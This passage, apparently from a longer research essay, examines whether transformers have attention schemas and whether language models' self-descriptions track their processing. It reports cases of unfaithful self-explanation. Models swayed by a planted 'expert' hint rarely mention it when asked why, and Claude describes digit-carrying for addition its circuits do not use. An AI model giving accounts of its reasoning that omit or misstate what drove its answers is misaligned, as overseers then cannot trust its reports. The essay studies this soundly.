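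They confirmed this on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John, using language models with random weights that couldn't do it. With a complicated enough mapping, these models still reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy. Someone could use the same method to "find" a spotlight in an untrained transformer, or in one trained on text that never mentions attention.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, especially linear ones. But networks may represent some information in more complicated ways, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found, however, that the mapping needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, so simplicity seems to reflect something the network has learned.

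The more promising results about a single focus don't depend on complicated mappings. AT2 uses one coefficient per head, the gaze experiment only changes where chosen heads attend, and the concept swaps in Claude are linear. But none tests all five commitments of the spotlight description. If a test of the whole description succeeded only with a mapping as complicated as another neural network, that success would be poor evidence that the transformer itself has a single focus.

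## What do attention schemas built for artificial networks contain?

Researchers have built attention schemas into several artificial networks. They know what each schema represents because they connected it to the network's own attention. These schemas can be compared with the spotlight description that a language model learns from text, which nobody connected to the model's own attention.

### A network with a real spotlight

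The spotlight description is almost literally true of the first of these networks. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to play catch. A ball, one black pixel, falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, and the network has to put a paddle under it. Outside a noise-free window of 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel except the ball has a 50 per cent chance of turning black at each step. The window starts on the ball, and the network has to move it one pixel at a time to keep up.

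Wilterson and Graziano divide the schema into a descriptive part and a predictive part. The descriptive part is a second grid, blank except for a black square that marks where the window is. It contains nothing about the ball or what the window does, so the network had to learn from experience that keeping the window on the ball makes a catch more likely. This learned knowledge is the predictive part.

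On each of ten steps, the network gained half a point if the ball was in the window and lost half a point if it wasn't, so perfect tracking earned 5 points. The network also gained 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss. Five networks with different random starting weights each played 150,000 training games. They ended up with about 3.5 points for tracking and 0.8 for catching. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the schema during test games, both scores fell sharply. Networks that trained without a working schema reached only about 0.4 points for tracking, although their windows still removed the noise.

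This result wasn't guaranteed, because a network without the schema could in principle locate its window by detecting the patch with no noise. Wilterson and Graziano concede that a larger network, or one given much more training, might have done so.

The window is a single focus with a location, and a separate part of the system directs its movement. The only spotlight feature it lacks is the ability to widen or narrow. The schema omits a lot, but it gives the window's position exactly and so doesn't distort anything. The experiment supports the idea that an accurate spotlight schema helps control a real spotlight, but it doesn't test an inaccurate schema. It also concerns only control, and *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining how a schema helps control attention doesn't yet explain why it would produce claims of awareness.

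### A schema that only gives hints

*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) tested a less accurate schema in nearly the same game. The network moved the black square itself, instead of the square following the window automatically. It earned points only for tracking and catching the ball, so it got no direct reward for keeping the square on the window.

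The network learned to use the square to keep track of its window anyway. A separate network that saw only the square could identify which of 64 positions the window occupied 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 60 per cent from the noisy picture alone and 81 per cent from the picture and square together. The square was often in a different column from the window, but this did not measurably harm tracking. The network scored 3.74 out of 4, compared with 3.73 for a network whose square was an exact copy.

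Piefke and colleagues then made the square move at random. It was still one black square of the right size, so it resembled the window as much as before, but the tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93. The network had never trained with a random square, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the comparison fits Graziano's emphasis on covariation, because an inaccurate square that changed with the window was as useful as a perfect copy, and much more useful than one that only looked like the window.

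The benefit also depended on the level of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window stood out, and randomising the square did little harm. The schema helped most at intermediate levels of noise, when the window was hard to locate from the picture. By the same reasoning, a language model would gain little from an attention schema if its later layers could easily recover what its heads had selected in some other way.

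Piefke and colleagues gave their network only one square to move, so the experiment can't show whether a network without that limit would represent its attention as a single focus.

### Predicting and editing transformer attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built a schema for the kind of attention that transformers use. Their networks control agents in simple two-dimensional worlds. In one world, the agents cooperate to keep randomly moving ghosts out of their view, and in another they clean a maze together. Each agent sees only its surroundings, which the network divides into patches, much as a language model divides text into tokens. At each step of the game, the network does the following:

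1. It calculates attention scores for the patches and an output, as a transformer does, using a query made from the average of all the patches.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, takes in this output and updates its state. This state serves as the schema.
3. From the schema, the network predicts what the final output of attention will be.
4. Also from the schema, it produces a mask of ones and zeros, with one number for each attention score.
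5. It multiplies the scores by the mask and recalculates the output of attention.
6. It uses this final output to choose the agent's next move.

If the scores for three patches are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the mask is 1, 0 and 1, the edited scores are 0.6, 0 and 0.1. The schema has switched off attention to the second patch. Training rewards the network for doing well in the game and penalises it for the squared error of its prediction:

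$$L = (\hat{h} - h)^2$$

Here h is the final output of attention and ĥ is the prediction.

In this design, the mask can let through any combination of patches, including two that are far apart, so attention isn't limited to one focus. The mask can also change completely from one step to the next.

The prediction is less clearly about attention than the black square was. The output of attention depends on how much weight each patch received and on what was in the patches. A network that predicted what the agent was about to see could therefore predict the output fairly well. So Liu and colleagues' schema mixes information about attention with information about its objects, whereas Graziano expects a brain to model the two separately.

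Liu and colleagues compared the design with four others. One had no recurrent network, and the other three placed one before attention, after it or alongside it. Over ten runs, the network with the schema did best, though they call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also tested versions that removed the mask or applied it to the agent's actions or to the output of attention instead of the scores. The two best versions were the original design and one that also used the schema's prediction to choose the next move. They acknowledge that the schema is far from a rich and coherent model of attention.

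### Judging another network's attention

Graziano thinks people use a model of attention to understand each other as well as to control themselves. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted Liu and colleagues' design to test whether a schema has a similar benefit for transformers. In the August 2025 revision, they trained networks with six attention heads to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For the networks with a schema, the training objective gave a weight of 0.95 to sorting the photographs and 0.05 to predicting their own attention.

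Each test involved two networks, a sender and a receiver. Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention scores of three randomly chosen heads in the sender while it sorted photographs. They kept one copy of each recording intact and shuffled the scores within each head in another. The receiver, which had previously learned to sort different photographs, then had to learn to tell intact recordings from shuffled ones. Only its final layers could change. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the actual accuracies were:

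| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

The sender's schema made far more difference than the receiver's. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention also becomes more regular, and so easier for others to judge. They draw on *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, in which Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict some of their own internal activity. According to Farrell and colleagues, this made every type of network tested simpler.

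Another possible explanation is that shuffling is easier to spot in a pattern of zeros. The recordings from senders with a schema contained the scores after masking, which could have set many of them to exactly zero. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a sender that had the mask but didn't learn to predict its attention.

The receiver's schema raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the sender also had one. When the sender had none, it raised accuracy by less than 2 points, which chance could easily explain given standard errors of about 1.2 points on each figure. So there is little sign that a network's schema of its own attention helps it judge a network whose attention is organised differently, even if both are small transformers trained on photographs.

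The networks with a schema were no better at sorting photographs or at learning to sort a second set. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefits were specific to judging attention and didn't come from having a more complex network. But it also means that the schema didn't measurably improve performance on the task that the network's own attention was serving, whereas it did in the game of catch.

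They also tested cooperation. Two networks took turns colouring the same picture and shared a reward on each turn:

$$R = \frac{0.5 \times \text{new pixels}}{1 + 1.7 \times \text{overlapping pixels}}$$

If the two networks coloured 100 new pixels without overlapping, their reward would be 50. A single overlapping pixel would reduce this to about 18.5, so each network benefited from predicting where its partner would colour. Average rewards were 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. Overlap averaged 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively, so one schema per team was enough to achieve most of the reduction. In the mixed teams, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema mainly made the network that had it easier to predict.

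### Compressing attention into codes

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, built a schema that works by compression. They reasoned that a transformer probably uses a limited number of distinct attention patterns, so a short list of codes might be enough to describe them. Their method, ASAC, adds a small network at the point where a head has calculated its scores but has not yet applied the softmax:

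1. An encoder turns the scores into vectors.
2. ASAC replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. The codebooks had between 64 and 1,024 entries.
3. A decoder reconstructs the scores from the chosen entries.
4. The network adds the reconstructed scores to the original ones and calculates the attention weights from the total.

Because the last step adds the reconstruction to the original scores, even a perfect reconstruction would change the attention it describes. In the earlier example of "muddy river bank", the scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0. Adding a perfect copy would double them to 4, 2 and 0, and the weight on "river" would rise from 0.67 to 0.87.

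Saxena and colleagues train the whole network to minimise one total:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{VQ}})$$

The first term measures mistakes on the main task, such as naming what is in a photograph. The second is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed scores. The third measures how far the encoder's vectors are from the codebook entries that replace them. They set λ to 0.01, so the main task counts much more heavily than the other two. The third term has two parts:

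$$L_{\text{VQ}} = \|\text{sg}[z] - e\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \text{sg}[e]\|^2$$

Here z is the encoder's vector, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first part therefore moves the entry towards the vector, and the second moves the vector towards the entry. Suppose the vector is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest entry is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.05. With β set to 1, as in the experiments, the two parts add up to 0.10.

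On ordinary image classification, transformers with ASAC did better on every dataset than transformers of about the same size without it. They also usually did better when one network had to handle several tasks. The largest gain, from 78.7 to 96.7 per cent accuracy, was on pictures of three dots, where the network had to judge either whether the dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of them were in the upper half. On a set of eye photographs, accuracy was 83.4 per cent with the old method and at best 83.5 per cent with ASAC. Results with deliberately misleading images were mixed, and under one kind of attack ASAC always did worse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

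The evidence from language is weaker. Saxena and colleagues added ASAC to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Accuracy rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but by less than one percentage point on the other five tests. By their description, the comparison model started with random weights in its last layer, while the ASAC model kept its trained ones, so some of the improvement could come from the trained weights rather than from ASAC.

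To see what the codes represented, Saxena and colleagues compared how often different tasks used them. A network used significantly different codes for everyday objects and house numbers, but the researchers found no significant difference between eight tasks on the eye photographs. They interpret this as the network reusing its codes for similar tasks. But the eight tasks also used similar photographs, so the codes may depend more on the type of picture than on the task.

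None of this involved a large conversational model. According to CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, a progress report on a European Union project, Graziano and a company called IndeepAI worked on a schema for transformer-based models but had not yet shown by November 2023 that it worked in conversation.

### What the built schemas share

| Network | What the schema contains | How it got this content | One focus? |
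|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | the exact position of the window | the researchers copied it in | yes |
| Piefke and colleagues | hints about the window's position | reward for playing well | yes, by design |
| Liu and colleagues; Farrell and colleagues | a state that predicts attention's output and produces a mask | prediction error and the main task | no |
| Saxena and colleagues | codes for patterns of attention scores | reconstruction error and the main task | no |

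All of these schemas depend on their own network's attention. In the transformer versions, training directly penalises a mismatch between the schema and the attention, as it does for DeepSeek's indexers. Piefke and colleagues' network had no such penalty, but it would have scored fewer points if the square hadn't helped it follow its own window.

A language model learns the spotlight description without this kind of correction. If its heads selected different tokens but it predicted the same next word, its training error would be the same.

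A network built with an attention schema can reduce its prediction error either by improving the schema or by making its attention easier to predict. Ordinary language training puts no comparable pressure on attention heads to behave more like a spotlight.

The transformer schemas don't include a single focus, a path along which attention travels or someone who directs it, so a transformer can have a useful schema without these parts of the spotlight model. A schema with a single focus might also be useful, but none of these experiments tested one in a transformer. Piefke and colleagues' results suggest that a single-focus schema might not need to be very accurate if it changed with the heads' attention.

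### Does the mechanism of attention matter?

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that transformer attention may be very different from attention in the brain, but they argue that the mechanism "should not change the underlying principles at work". Both kinds of attention select, and what a system selects shapes its behaviour, so a system that can predict attention can better predict behaviour, its own or someone else's. This holds whether the selection comes from competing neurons or several attention heads.

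If Farrell and colleagues are right, nobody can reject the idea of a transformer schema just because a transformer lacks the brain's machinery. But their argument supports only the claim that different systems can each benefit from a model of their own attention. Defending the text-learned spotlight description requires the further claim that a model of one system's attention can serve as a model of another's. Farrell and colleagues don't argue for this, and they adapted their own schema to the transformer and trained it on the transformer's attention.

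Their experiment contains one case of transfer, in which a receiver that had learned to predict its own attention was better at judging a sender with a schema. But the receiver first had to train on 1,314 labelled recordings of sender networks' attention. Similar training could perhaps connect the text-learned description to the attention heads, but the argument about mechanism doesn't provide that connection.

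Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, are more concerned with what a schema should contain. They want researchers to "move beyond the spotlight metaphor" and think of attention as a changing set of priorities. They draw on philosophers such as Sebastian Watzl, who argues that attention organises the mind by putting some things at the centre and others at the periphery. On their proposal, an AI system's attention schema should represent four things:

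- what the system is prioritising
- how its priorities change over time
- what they predict about later processing
- how the system uses them for control

None of the built schemas clearly contains all four. Wilterson and Graziano's grid contains only the current position of attention, and the network had to learn the rest. Liu and colleagues' schema has a memory, a prediction and a means of control, but it doesn't separate the priorities from the things prioritised. ASAC describes the current scores but has no memory of how they have changed.

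This proposal is compatible with Farrell and colleagues' position, because a principle that holds for every kind of attention can still require different contents for different kinds. A list of priorities also has a practical advantage over a spotlight, because it can rank several things highly without implying that they are in one place. But a list doesn't remove the problem of merging. In the earlier example of two heads, token 1 ranks first for head A and last for head B, so a schema would need either a separate list for each head or a single list that hides this difference.

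Normandale and colleagues base the proposal mainly on philosophical accounts of human attention, not on measurements of transformers. People also write about attention in terms of priorities, as when they say that something is "at the back of my mind" or "my main concern". A language model can learn this description from text, just as it learns the spotlight description. The priority description might fit the attention heads better, but, as with the spotlight description, learning it from text would not make it change when the heads' attention changed.

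## Do language models' descriptions of attention track their own processing?

A language model that writes "I'm focusing on your second paragraph" could be doing any of three things:

- It may be repeating a fixed phrase. People write such sentences when they help each other, so the model writes them too, whatever its attention heads are doing.
- It may be using book knowledge. A model can correctly say that a transformer has many attention heads because it has read about them, as a physiologist can describe blood flow in the brain.
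- It may be reporting a state that changes with the network's attention. If the heads had drawn on the third paragraph instead, the state would have been different, and so would the sentence.

To pass Graziano's test of covariation, a state must change with the network's attention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a similar requirement for introspective reports, called grounding. A model may accurately describe itself as "a transformer-based language model", but if it learned this in training, it would give the same description whatever was happening inside it.

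Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't count. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, are more lenient. They reject a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing, but they accept its correct inference about its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A model could make that inference from how odd its own writing looks.

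### Asking a model what it is focusing on

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*. They changed the capitalisation of one word in each of 500 neutral sentences, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to name the single word that had received its "primary focus".

| How the chosen word appeared | How often the model named it |
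|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 12.6% |
| First letter capitalised, other words in lower case | 56.2% |
| Alternating capitals, other words in lower case | 76.8% |
| All capitals, other words in lower case | 93.0% |

Words in capitals also drew more attention weight from later words. Dillitzer and colleagues acknowledge that models may make up such reports but conclude that these reflect the model's processing.

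The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. The capitals are visible in the text, so anyone asked which word stands out would name the capitalised one without knowing anything about the network. Dillitzer and colleagues also scored whether the model named the word they had picked, but not whether it named the word with the most attention weight, so the 12.6 per cent for ordinary sentences doesn't measure accuracy.

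A single capital letter raised the share of trials in which the model named the word from 12.6 to 56.2 per cent, but hardly changed the attention maps. This suggests that the reports followed the text, since reports that tracked average attention should have changed much less. However, the maps average over heads, so a few important heads could have shifted without changing the maps much.

### Telling a model where to attend

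In *Attention Instruction*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024) tested whether words can direct a model's attention, as Posner's instructions direct a person's. They gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer. They added two sentences that said where the answer was and told the model to rely mainly on that part.

The instruction worked when it named a numbered document, such as "document 2". In Mistral-Instruct-v0.2, the average attention from the last token to the named document rose, whether or not that document contained the answer. Llama-2-chat became 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate when the instruction named the right document, and up to 25 points less accurate when it named a wrong one.

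Instructions that named a place instead, such as the "midsection" of the search results, had little effect. The models could follow such words only when the researchers attached them to the documents as labels, so the heads probably found the right document by matching the label in the instruction to the label in the text. The spotlight description implies that attention can go to a place itself, which these models didn't seem able to do on request.

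An instruction can also affect different heads in opposite ways. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that tell a model to suppress a concept with prompts that simply mention it. Average attention to the concept was slightly lower under suppression, but some heads in the middle layers attended to it more. In one head, the share of attention going to the concept rose by 0.068. If the model had said "I'm ignoring it", that would have roughly described the average but not that head.

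These experiments show that words can change a model's attention, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models to report what they had attended to. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model's spotlight descriptions, which present attention as a single focus that moves and widens, change with what its heads select.

### What models say influenced their answers

A large attention weight can have little effect on a model's answer, so it may be fairer to judge the model's report by what influenced the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to score such reports. A model is given a question and extra information, and it adds a line to its answer stating which pieces of that information it relied on. Leaving out a piece that influenced the answer is an omission error, and listing one that had no influence is a false attribution.

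A model can't score well by repeating a fixed phrase. If it always said it relied on the piece it was given, it would score 0.50, the same as guessing, even if the piece nearly always influenced its answer. Bob's broken arm schema would also score 0.50.

Models can omit a strong influence on their answers when they explain them. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) put a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying an expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. The sentence made three of the four models tested 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four mentioned the expert in no more than 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the other did in 6.4 per cent.

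Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation can leave out a cause and still depend on it internally. To test for this dependence, he found a direction in the models' internal activity that represented which option the expert had named, and changed the activity along it while each model was explaining its answer. In one model this had a clear effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model rather than from changing what it represented about the expert.

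A model's citation can be accurate without coming from a record of what the model used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it cites a document. Those parts relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same people or things, and much less on how the model had put its answer together. A reader with no access to the network could cite sources in the same way.

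### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's processing and its description comes from a 2025 study of addition by Anthropic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use it as an example. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 and found two paths running in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature, or pattern of activity, for adding something near 36 to something near 60.
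2. The other path finds the last digit. It works like a lookup table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

A total in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

This description accurately explains how people add on paper, and Claude could get the right answer by following it if asked to write out the steps. But neither of the two paths carries a 1, so the description isn't a simplified version of them. Claude learned one way to add and another way to explain addition, and nothing in training required them to match.

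The spotlight description could easily have arisen the same way. The addition example shows that a model can learn to do a task one way and learn to describe it another way, but not that this always happens.

### Can a sentence describe parallel processing?

Barez and colleagues think the architecture makes such mismatches likely. A transformer processes information in many components at once, but it can write its explanation only one word at a time. They argue that a single narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal paths, so it will usually leave out some that matter. The paths can also be redundant. In one of their examples, a model works out the square root of 144 in several written steps, and deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change its answer because the model can reach 12 by another route.

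If this argument showed that no sequential description could be faithful to a parallel process, it would rule out the spotlight description immediately. But it doesn't show this, for several reasons:

- The order of words need not match the order of events. Someone can write "two paths ran at the same time, and their results were combined", which is a sequential description of a parallel process.
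- An explanation doesn't have to be complete. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful one can be an idealised causal model that leaves out many computations, and Graziano expects an attention schema to leave out even more.
- On hard problems, a model may write down intermediate results and then read them back. The written steps are then part of the computation, which really is partly sequential.
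- Much of the evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones, but they present this as likely rather than established.

A model's description of its attention can covary with that attention without being complete. A complete report is practically impossible because a transformer has thousands of heads selecting at once. But a model that could say only "mostly the first passage" or "mostly the second passage" would meet the covariation test if its answer reliably changed with its attention.

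### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't connect a model's descriptions to its processing, further training might. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first published this work in 2025. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B:

- What kind of text activates a given internal feature?
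- How would the output change if researchers replaced some of the internal activity with activity from another text?
- How would the answer change if they removed part of the input?

In each case, they got the correct answers by experimenting on the model. They also wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than other models can, so they trained several models to explain the same Llama. These are their average scores for describing features that they had held back from training, out of 100:

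| Model giving the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model being explained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another close relative | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 or 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different company | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

Training helped a lot, and Llama explained itself better than the much larger model or the unrelated one explained it. Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation on all three kinds of question. But Llama's close relatives did just as well on features, so the advantage may come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores support this, rising from 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's vectors to 74.1 when the researchers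 first aligned the two models' representations.

The setup also differs from ordinary introspection. Li and colleagues asked about a feature by including the relevant vector in the explaining model's input, so the model didn't have to find anything in its own ongoing activity. The explaining model was also a retrained copy of Llama, while the model it explained was not retrained.

The question about removing text is the most relevant to attention because the right answer depends on which text the model uses. A similar method could train a model to say which passage its attention heads had drawn on. If this worked, the training would have connected the word "focus" to the network's attention, but the result wouldn't show that the connection existed before training.

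A model can also score well by using the text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined existing tasks in which models learn to predict labels based on their own internal activity, and found that the labels were often predictable from the input. When the input no longer predicted the labels, performance fell almost to chance.

### Detecting a planted thought

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's internal activity while leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this by concept injection. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text to get a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activity during another conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

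Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. In the "all caps" example, Opus 4.1 said it noticed something and related it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the other details in their reports. The two models were the most capable tested, and much more capable models have since replaced them.

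Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters to detect changes to their own internal activity. He altered this activity in some runs but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. In the largest set of trials, on two models, their answers would have identified the altered run in a pair 50.07 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A smaller set of trials on three models included changes to individual attention heads, which the models couldn't detect either.

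Several of the models gave much the same answer whether or not a run had been altered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported no change in every run with a usable answer, altered or not. Mistral-7B-Instruct reported a change in 95 per cent of altered runs and 90 per cent of unaltered ones.

A simple classifier trained on the activity of these two models could still detect the alteration with 96 and 75 per cent accuracy, and it made no errors on the test examples when it read later layers. After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen on 800 examples, the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs, although the alterations were new to it. The original Qwen also seemed to register something, because it was less confident in its unvarying answer when Ferrara had altered its activity. So a network can contain a state that tracks a change without its words depending on that state.

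### The heads behind a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how models produce such a report when they succeed. They gave three models a text with ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of those words or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none".

| Model | Correct word, when there was an injection | Correct "none", when there wasn't |
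|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time. These models did much better than Ferrara's, probably because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately.

Two small groups of attention heads influence the reports. The gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports an injection. Zou and colleagues selected 32 of them in each model, or about 3 to 4 per cent of its heads. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The router heads, one or two in a later layer, help determine which word the model names. They attend to the token just after the affected word.

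Zou and colleagues then injected a concept at one word but forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. Although the text was unchanged, the models now most often named that other word, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. So in this task, changing where particular heads attend changes what the model reports.

Nothing in the experiment shows that the model represents the heads' attention. The heads produce the report, so redirecting them can change it without any such representation, even though the result may look like the covariation that the theory requires. Similarly, GPT-2's name mover heads help produce the name "Mary". If researchers make them attend to "John" instead, the model will tend to write "John", but that word is not a report about attention. The models in Zou and colleagues' experiment were also answering a question about the injection, not about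 the router heads, and redirecting those heads made the answer wrong. A schema would need a separate state that represents where attention is, and the report would have to draw on that state.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed one of nine sentences in published copies of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. Early in training, a simple classifier could identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activity 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

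The classifier was also right 37.2 per cent of the time before any training, when the network's weights were still random. A strong disturbance therefore leaves a trace that later parts of the network can easily detect, and a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect itself. The trace in the untrained network varies with the location of the disturbance, but the network can't be using it to control anything, so finding a state that varies with attention would be only part of the evidence for a schema.

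### An experiment on focus

A better test would change which passage a model's attention heads use while keeping the text constant, then check whether an internal "focus" variable and the model's report also change. This test builds on a proposal by Normandale and colleagues to find a candidate self-modelling variable inside a model and perturb it. They argue that if the model's priorities and reports both shift predictably, its reports are more than a pattern learned from text. They offer this as a test for consciousness, but it is also useful for the narrower question of whether a model has an attention schema.

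The experiment could run as follows:

1. Give the model two passages of equal length with different answers to a question, such as when a bridge opened. Find the heads whose attention determines which answer it gives.
2. Now use pairs of passages that give the same answer in different words. In ordinary runs, record which passage these heads favour, and look for a direction in the residual stream that predicts it. This direction is the candidate focus variable.
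3. In new runs, make the heads favour the other passage while the model answers. The question, the passages and the answer all stay the same, so the text contains no clue.
4. Stop interfering with the heads, and ask the model which passage it was focusing on when it answered.
5. In separate runs, leave the heads alone and change the focus variable directly. See whether the report changes, and whether the heads then attend to a different passage.

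Step 5 is Normandale and colleagues' test, and step 3 adds a test in the opposite direction, from attention to the variable. The interference stops before the question so that the altered heads can't simply copy a passage's name into the report, as the router heads do.

Researchers already have ways to shift attention in a running model. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several, including one that adds a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. But this can take attention from the wrong places. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its weight to passage A, 0.05 to passage B and 0.65 to everything else. Adding 3 to the scores for B multiplies its share by about 20 before the weights are rescaled, and they become:

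- passage A: 0.30 / 1.95 ≈ 0.15
- passage B: 1.00 / 1.95 ≈ 0.51
- everything else: 0.65 / 1.95 ≈ 0.33

About two thirds of the attention B gained came from outside the two passages. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports a more extreme case in audio language models, where only 17 per cent of the attention a segment gained came from the competing segments and the rest came from the prompt and the attention sink. Swapping the two passages' weights would be cleaner, with A getting 0.05, B getting 0.30 and everything else keeping 0.65.

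The experiment would also need several controls. Researchers should fix the location of the focus variable before seeing any results, and compare the variable with a direction fitted to scrambled labels, as Eftekharizadeh did. They should repeat the test with two copies of the same passage, because otherwise the variable might track the wording the heads picked up rather than the fact that they attended to it. Finally, they should show the same text to an unaltered copy of the model and ask which passage a human reader would probably focus on.

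| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The variable and the report follow the heads, and changing the variable alters both attention and the report | The spotlight description works as a crude schema of the transformer |
| The variable follows the heads and helps control them, but the report doesn't change | The network has something like a schema, but its spotlight talk isn't connected to it |
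| The variable and the report follow the heads, but changing the variable doesn't affect attention | The model can monitor its attention, but there is no evidence that it uses the variable for control |
| The report stays the same and matches the guess about a human reader | The description is a model of human attention |
| The report stays the same and doesn't match that guess either | The report is probably a fixed phrase |

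Researchers could test the single focus by directing half of the influential heads to passage A and half to passage B. A schema that merges many selections might then represent a broad focus, or whichever passage had more influence overall. Its state should shift gradually or switch as researchers move more heads from A to B. If the model kept describing the same narrow focus until every head had moved, that focus would be a poor summary of what the heads were doing.

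A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because researchers might have looked for the focus variable in the wrong layer or assumed too simple a form for it. They could make it more informative by training a copy of the model to report which passage its heads had used, as Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report alterations. If the trained copy succeeded and the original didn't, that would show that the information was available but that the original model's descriptions of its focus were not based on it.

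## What decides which system a description is a model of?

A description can fit one system closely and still describe another badly. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, gives the example of a chess program that has to work out the board position after a series of moves. It mistakenly represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the plan. The representation matches the stalemate perfectly but is a bad match for the position the program needed. Nobody could tell from the representation alone which position it was supposed to show.

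The spotlight description depicts one movable focus that someone directs, whether it is a fairly good model of human attention or a bad model of a transformer. So its accuracy can't determine which system it is a model of, and philosophers disagree about what does.

### The candidate targets

Suppose a novel contains the sentence: "You have my full attention," he said, counting the tiles behind her head. A language model learns the spotlight description from many sentences like this one, and the description could be a model of at least four things:

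- **Human attention.** The man is attending to the tiles.
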